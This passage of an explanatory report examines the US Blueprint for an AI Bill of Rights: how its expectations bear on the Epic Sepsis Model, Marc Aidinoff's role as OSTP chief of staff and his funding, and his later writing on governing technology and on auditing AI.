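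Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes later work at the same university that supported this criticism, in which the model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

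The model clearly meets the two-part test because it could affect a patient's healthcare. Its original version was a form of logistic regression, the method Venkatasubramanian used to show how unclear the label "AI" is, but OSTP's test doesn't depend on whether a system is called AI.

If Epic and the hospitals had followed OSTP's expectations, they would have consulted medical experts and affected communities from design through purchase and maintenance. Doctors and nurses could have warned them how many false alerts a ward can handle. Epic would have had to record such concerns and reconsider the model in response, though it could have kept pre-launch consultation confidential. OSTP also asked developers to check the quality of the outcome a model learns to predict. That check should have raised doubts about the billing codes before any hospital used the model.

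OSTP expected testing to match real conditions as closely as possible, and to be repeated where a new setting differed materially from the last. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) found in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the original model scored from 0.65 to 0.84 at four health systems, so one hospital's result was a poor guide to another's. OSTP also wanted developers to compare a system with existing human practice and to treat human performance as the minimum standard. For the sepsis model, that would mean asking whether it found patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed.

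After installation, hospitals would have had to keep measuring the model's accuracy and recalibrate it when necessary. OSTP said this monitoring should test whether predictions were correct, "not just a human operator's determination of their accuracy". For sepsis, that means counting the cases doctors missed as well as those they treated. The monitoring should also cover how well staff were responding, which could have revealed alert fatigue.

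OSTP wanted researchers, journalists and auditors to have access to the complete, working system so that they could evaluate it independently. The developer should not be able to withdraw that access without a good reason. The Michigan researchers could test the model because their health system was running it, but an outsider would have needed Epic's cooperation. OSTP's expectation would have helped outsiders if it had not made access subject to intellectual property law, since the model was proprietary.

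These steps would probably have exposed the model's weaknesses earlier, but OSTP did not say how many false alerts are too many. That question remains for the second version. Epic released it in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This was a month after the Blueprint, too soon for the Blueprint to have prompted it. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at the four health systems, after each had tuned it on its own records. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, better than the original at every site. But when they set the alert to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. They advised hospitals to test the model locally and plan for false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

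## What did Marc Aidinoff do at OSTP and on the Blueprint?

Aidinoff managed OSTP's staff for nearly all of the year between the project's launch and the Blueprint's publication, and he was almost certainly still chief of staff when it came out. He therefore shared responsibility for getting it finished, but there is no evidence that he wrote any of it.

### His career before OSTP

Aidinoff graduated from Harvard in 2012 and completed a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2021, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Marc Aidinoff*. He worked for then-Vice President Joe Biden as assistant director for domestic and economic policy from 2013 to 2015. The White House also listed jobs in data analytics at OpenLabs USA and Civis Analytics.

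He is a historian who studies how the United States computerised its welfare system. According to Harvard University's *Marc Aidinoff*, he is now an assistant professor at Harvard, and his forthcoming book, *Rebooting Liberalism*, covers 1974 to 2004 and focuses on Southern politics.

This research is close in subject to the Blueprint's examples of software that cuts off public benefits. OSTP had other sources on the subject, including a panel on social welfare, so the similarity doesn't establish that he influenced those examples.

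### Who paid him at first

Aidinoff reportedly joined OSTP with outside funding. In August 2021 an OSTP official wrote in an internal email that the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. Politico reported the email, and Senator Chuck Grassley cited it in a letter to OSTP's director (Grassley, 2023). Schmidt Futures is the philanthropic initiative of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Aidinoff was to join as a "Day One" fellow of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), whose Day One Project had more than twenty backers. He reportedly spent six weeks on the fellowship.

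The arrangement drew criticism six months before the Blueprint came out. Winters (2022), a lawyer at EPIC, argued in *Playing Both Sides* that it gave Schmidt, who had heavy investments in AI companies, even more influence over AI policy. He pointed out that Schmidt had also chaired a national commission on AI that urged more spending on research but made no specific recommendations for protecting individuals. Schmidt was also a founder and board member of Civis Analytics. Aidinoff had worked there, which Winters did not mention.

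A conflict of interest was a reasonable concern, since Aidinoff's duties came to include algorithmic accountability. But Winters did not mention the Blueprint, and no known source reports that Schmidt or his foundation influenced it. The Blueprint called for the kind of protections that Winters accused the commission of neglecting, so it is unlikely that either had a large influence. Nobody outside government, however, can compare the final text with earlier drafts.

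### What the chief of staff did

Aidinoff became a senior adviser and acting chief of staff in autumn 2021, and OSTP announced his permanent appointment on 20 January 2022. According to the White House, he was to coordinate the work of the director and six divisions: climate and environment, energy, health and life sciences, science and society, technology, and policy. The announcement listed pandemic preparedness, "algorithmic accountability" and cancer as part of that work.

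Aidinoff's deputy, Kevin Lo, helped him run the office from day to day, and Jenny Gao, an adviser to the director, was to oversee the planning and completion of complex projects.

The Blueprint was mainly the work of the Science and Society division, which Nelson had led since the start of the administration. The division had its own chief of staff, Ami Fields-Meyer, who probably dealt with the drafting more often than Aidinoff did. The project was under way before Aidinoff took over as acting chief of staff, since Venkatasubramanian had joined months earlier.

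A drafter chooses a paper's principles, examples and wording. A chief of staff typically decides which projects get the director's time, sets deadlines, makes sure the right people read a draft and settles disputes between divisions. This coordination can matter a great deal to a paper that the whole government has to accept, such as the Blueprint, and a chief of staff may also ask for changes to the text. But no known source describes Aidinoff doing any of these things on the Blueprint.

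He may have mattered most in February 2022, when Lander resigned 18 days after the announcement of Aidinoff's appointment. Aidinoff stayed on, which gave the office some continuity, but Nelson, the new head of OSTP, already led the project and needed little explanation of it.

The Institute for Advanced Study lists Aidinoff as "Chief of Staff and Senior Advisor" from 2021 to 2023 without separating the two posts. On 15 November 2022, six weeks after the Blueprint appeared, the White House (2022) announced that Asad Ramzanali, OSTP's director of legislative affairs, would succeed him as chief of staff. Aidinoff was therefore almost certainly chief of staff when the Blueprint was published. He probably remained as a senior adviser into 2023, which would explain the Institute's end date.

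### Who has received credit for the Blueprint

OSTP published the Blueprint in its own name. Nelson, Friedler and Fields-Meyer signed OSTP's accompanying announcement and wrote in it that they had "led a year-long process to develop this framework". Aidinoff did not sign the announcement.

Others have since given Nelson and Friedler more specific credit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Alondra Nelson* says she "led a team in writing" the Blueprint, and Colby College billed Friedler as the Blueprint's co-author for a talk there in April 2023. Hendrix introduced Venkatasubramanian as someone whose thinking and work had gone into the paper. There seems to be no similar description of Fields-Meyer, whose documented part is the announcement and managing the division.

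Aidinoff did not sign the announcement, but this proves little about his role, because Venkatasubramanian, who contributed to the Blueprint and had already left OSTP, did not sign it either. Venkatasubramanian has described the drafting in detail, while no interview or talk by Aidinoff about it has been found. The press reports that name Aidinoff are about his pay.

Two sources connect Aidinoff with the Blueprint by name. When the White House announced his successor, it listed "launching the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" among OSTP's achievements under Aidinoff's leadership, along with the revival of the Cancer Moonshot (Biden's cancer research programme) and the first steps in carrying out the CHIPS and Science Act. A chief of staff gets this kind of credit for whatever the office does, so the list doesn't suggest that he wrote the Blueprint or ran the cancer research.

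The other source is his Harvard University faculty profile, which says he "helped lead a team of 150 policymakers" on initiatives including the Blueprint and guidance on public access to federally funded research. OSTP's entire staff numbered 150, so the profile almost certainly refers to his management of the whole office, not to a team of 150 working on the Blueprint.

Nelson discussed the Blueprint at some length in a Reimagining the Internet podcast interview, *Alondra Nelson, Biden’s Head of Science and Technology Policy, talks AI*. She traced it to a wider effort to change how OSTP dealt with the public. The office hired professional science communicators, perhaps for the first time, and she told her team to accept that they had to work amid low trust in government. She did not mention Aidinoff in this account.

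### His chapter on earlier technologies

Aidinoff has since published views on governing AI that resemble parts of the Blueprint. The fullest statement is a 2025 book chapter with David Kaiser, a physicist and historian of science at MIT. Aidinoff and Kaiser, in *We’ve Been Here Before*, argued for three principles:

- Researchers cannot police themselves well enough once a technology leaves the laboratory.
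- Oversight must include people outside the research community.
- Reviews must recur, because technologies and their uses both change.

They based these on three historical cases, beginning with nuclear weapons. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to stop publishing their results on nuclear fission, and some refused. He then proposed that journals accept papers but hold some back until it was safe to print them, which still depended on goodwill. The effort also backfired when Soviet physicists noticed that articles on fission had become scarce in a leading American journal, took this to confirm their suspicions, and pressed their government to take the matter more seriously.

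State control also had problems. After the war, Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Officials used the secrecy rules to silence critics, whose lawyers often could not see the relevant information. Despite the secrecy, the Soviet Union soon built its own bombs. The case is therefore as much a warning about unaccountable government as about self-policing.

Aidinoff and Kaiser's most hopeful example is recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. In 1974 a group of biologists called for a voluntary pause in some experiments, and the following year a meeting of almost entirely life scientists at Asilomar in California recommended safety rules. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves, but Aidinoff and Kaiser emphasised what happened next in Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT. The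 mayor held a public hearing in June 1976. A review board that included doctors and other residents met twice a week that autumn, under threat of a complete ban if it could not agree on rules the city council would accept. The board went beyond the federal guidelines by asking for site inspections and a local biohazards committee, and the council passed an ordinance in February 1977.

Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, and Aidinoff and Kaiser argued that clear rules and public trust had helped. The history shows that local regulation does not have to drive an industry away. It is weaker evidence that regulation attracted one, because companies had an obvious reason to settle near Harvard and MIT.

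Their third case is about forensic technology, mainly the polygraph, or lie detector. American judges resisted it from 1922, when one refused to admit a test in a murder trial, and later expert reviews supported their caution. But the courts' restrictions did little to limit its use elsewhere. In 1983, a congressional research office found "only limited scientific evidence" for the polygraph and estimated that employers outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year.

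Aidinoff and Kaiser thought facial recognition was following the same course. They cited federal tests in which nearly all the algorithms had large disparities, with false matches more than 100 times as common for Black men from West Africa as for white men from Eastern Europe. Police forces could still buy such software without any regulation or common standard. They thought fingerprinting had a better history because experts had reviewed it for decades and reassessed it after serious mistakes.

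### How the chapter compares with the Blueprint

All three principles have counterparts in the Blueprint, in which OSTP asked for independent evaluation, consultation with affected communities and monitoring after a system is in use. But Aidinoff and Kaiser went further on enforcement. The Cambridge board worked under the threat of a ban, whereas OSTP could only ask companies to consult people. If voluntary restraint has "rarely (if ever)" been sufficient, as they wrote, the Blueprint could not have been sufficient without laws or regulations to back it up. They did not draw this conclusion or discuss the Blueprint in their argument.

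The resemblance is poor evidence that Aidinoff contributed these ideas to the Blueprint. The chapter came out more than two years later, so he may have learned these ideas from the project. Kaiser may also have supplied some of the argument, since he had co-written "Self-Censorship Is Not Enough" in 2012. Nelson told Reimagining the Internet that her own scholarship had criticised experts for leaving out other voices, which is a simpler explanation for OSTP's interest in consultation.

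### *Auditing AI*

In 2026 Aidinoff and Nelson published *Auditing AI*, a short introduction for general readers, with nine co-authors. According to *Auditing AI Book Released*, by the ESC Center at the University of Michigan, the center commissioned the book, and the group, which calls itself the Marquand House Collective, also includes computer scientists, a lawyer and journalists. Nelson said they wrote the first draft together during a week in Princeton.

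They use "AI audit" to mean a systematic test of how a system behaves. Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author, explained in Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026) that auditors usually work from outside, feeding inputs into the system and measuring the outputs. Financial auditors have an easier job because companies must give them their records.

One of the book's examples is SABRE, the reservation system that American Airlines built for travel agents. Rival airlines noticed that their flights were often missing from the search results and gathered data to prove it. When a federal regulator investigated in 1983, the airline's president said it had created the system to give its own flights preferential display, according to HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), a review of the book. The regulator eventually banned the practice. The example is useful because it shows that the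 rivals' audit needed a body with legal powers to act on its evidence.

Another example is a formula for deciding which patients should be first in line for a donated kidney. HASTAC described how auditors measured its effects by age, gender, geography and race, and how the results forced a debate about who should get the chance to live longer. People still have to decide which of the differences found by an audit are fair.

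*Auditing AI* overlaps most with the Blueprint's call for independent evaluation. OSTP wanted outside evaluators to have access to the working system, and the book also covers what they can do when a company refuses. This has become more pressing because companies, Metaxa said, were now less willing to share data with researchers. Metaxa told Penn Engineering that the authors hoped regulators might require companies to cooperate with auditors.

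Nelson herself connected *Auditing AI* with the Blueprint. She told Reimagining the Internet that some states had used the Blueprint as model legislation and that schools had taught it, and she hoped the book would become a similar public tool. She also said that auditing "never stops" because the systems keep changing, and OSTP had similarly asked for continued monitoring. Because Nelson co-wrote the book, it would probably have resembled the Blueprint even if Aidinoff had worked on neither.
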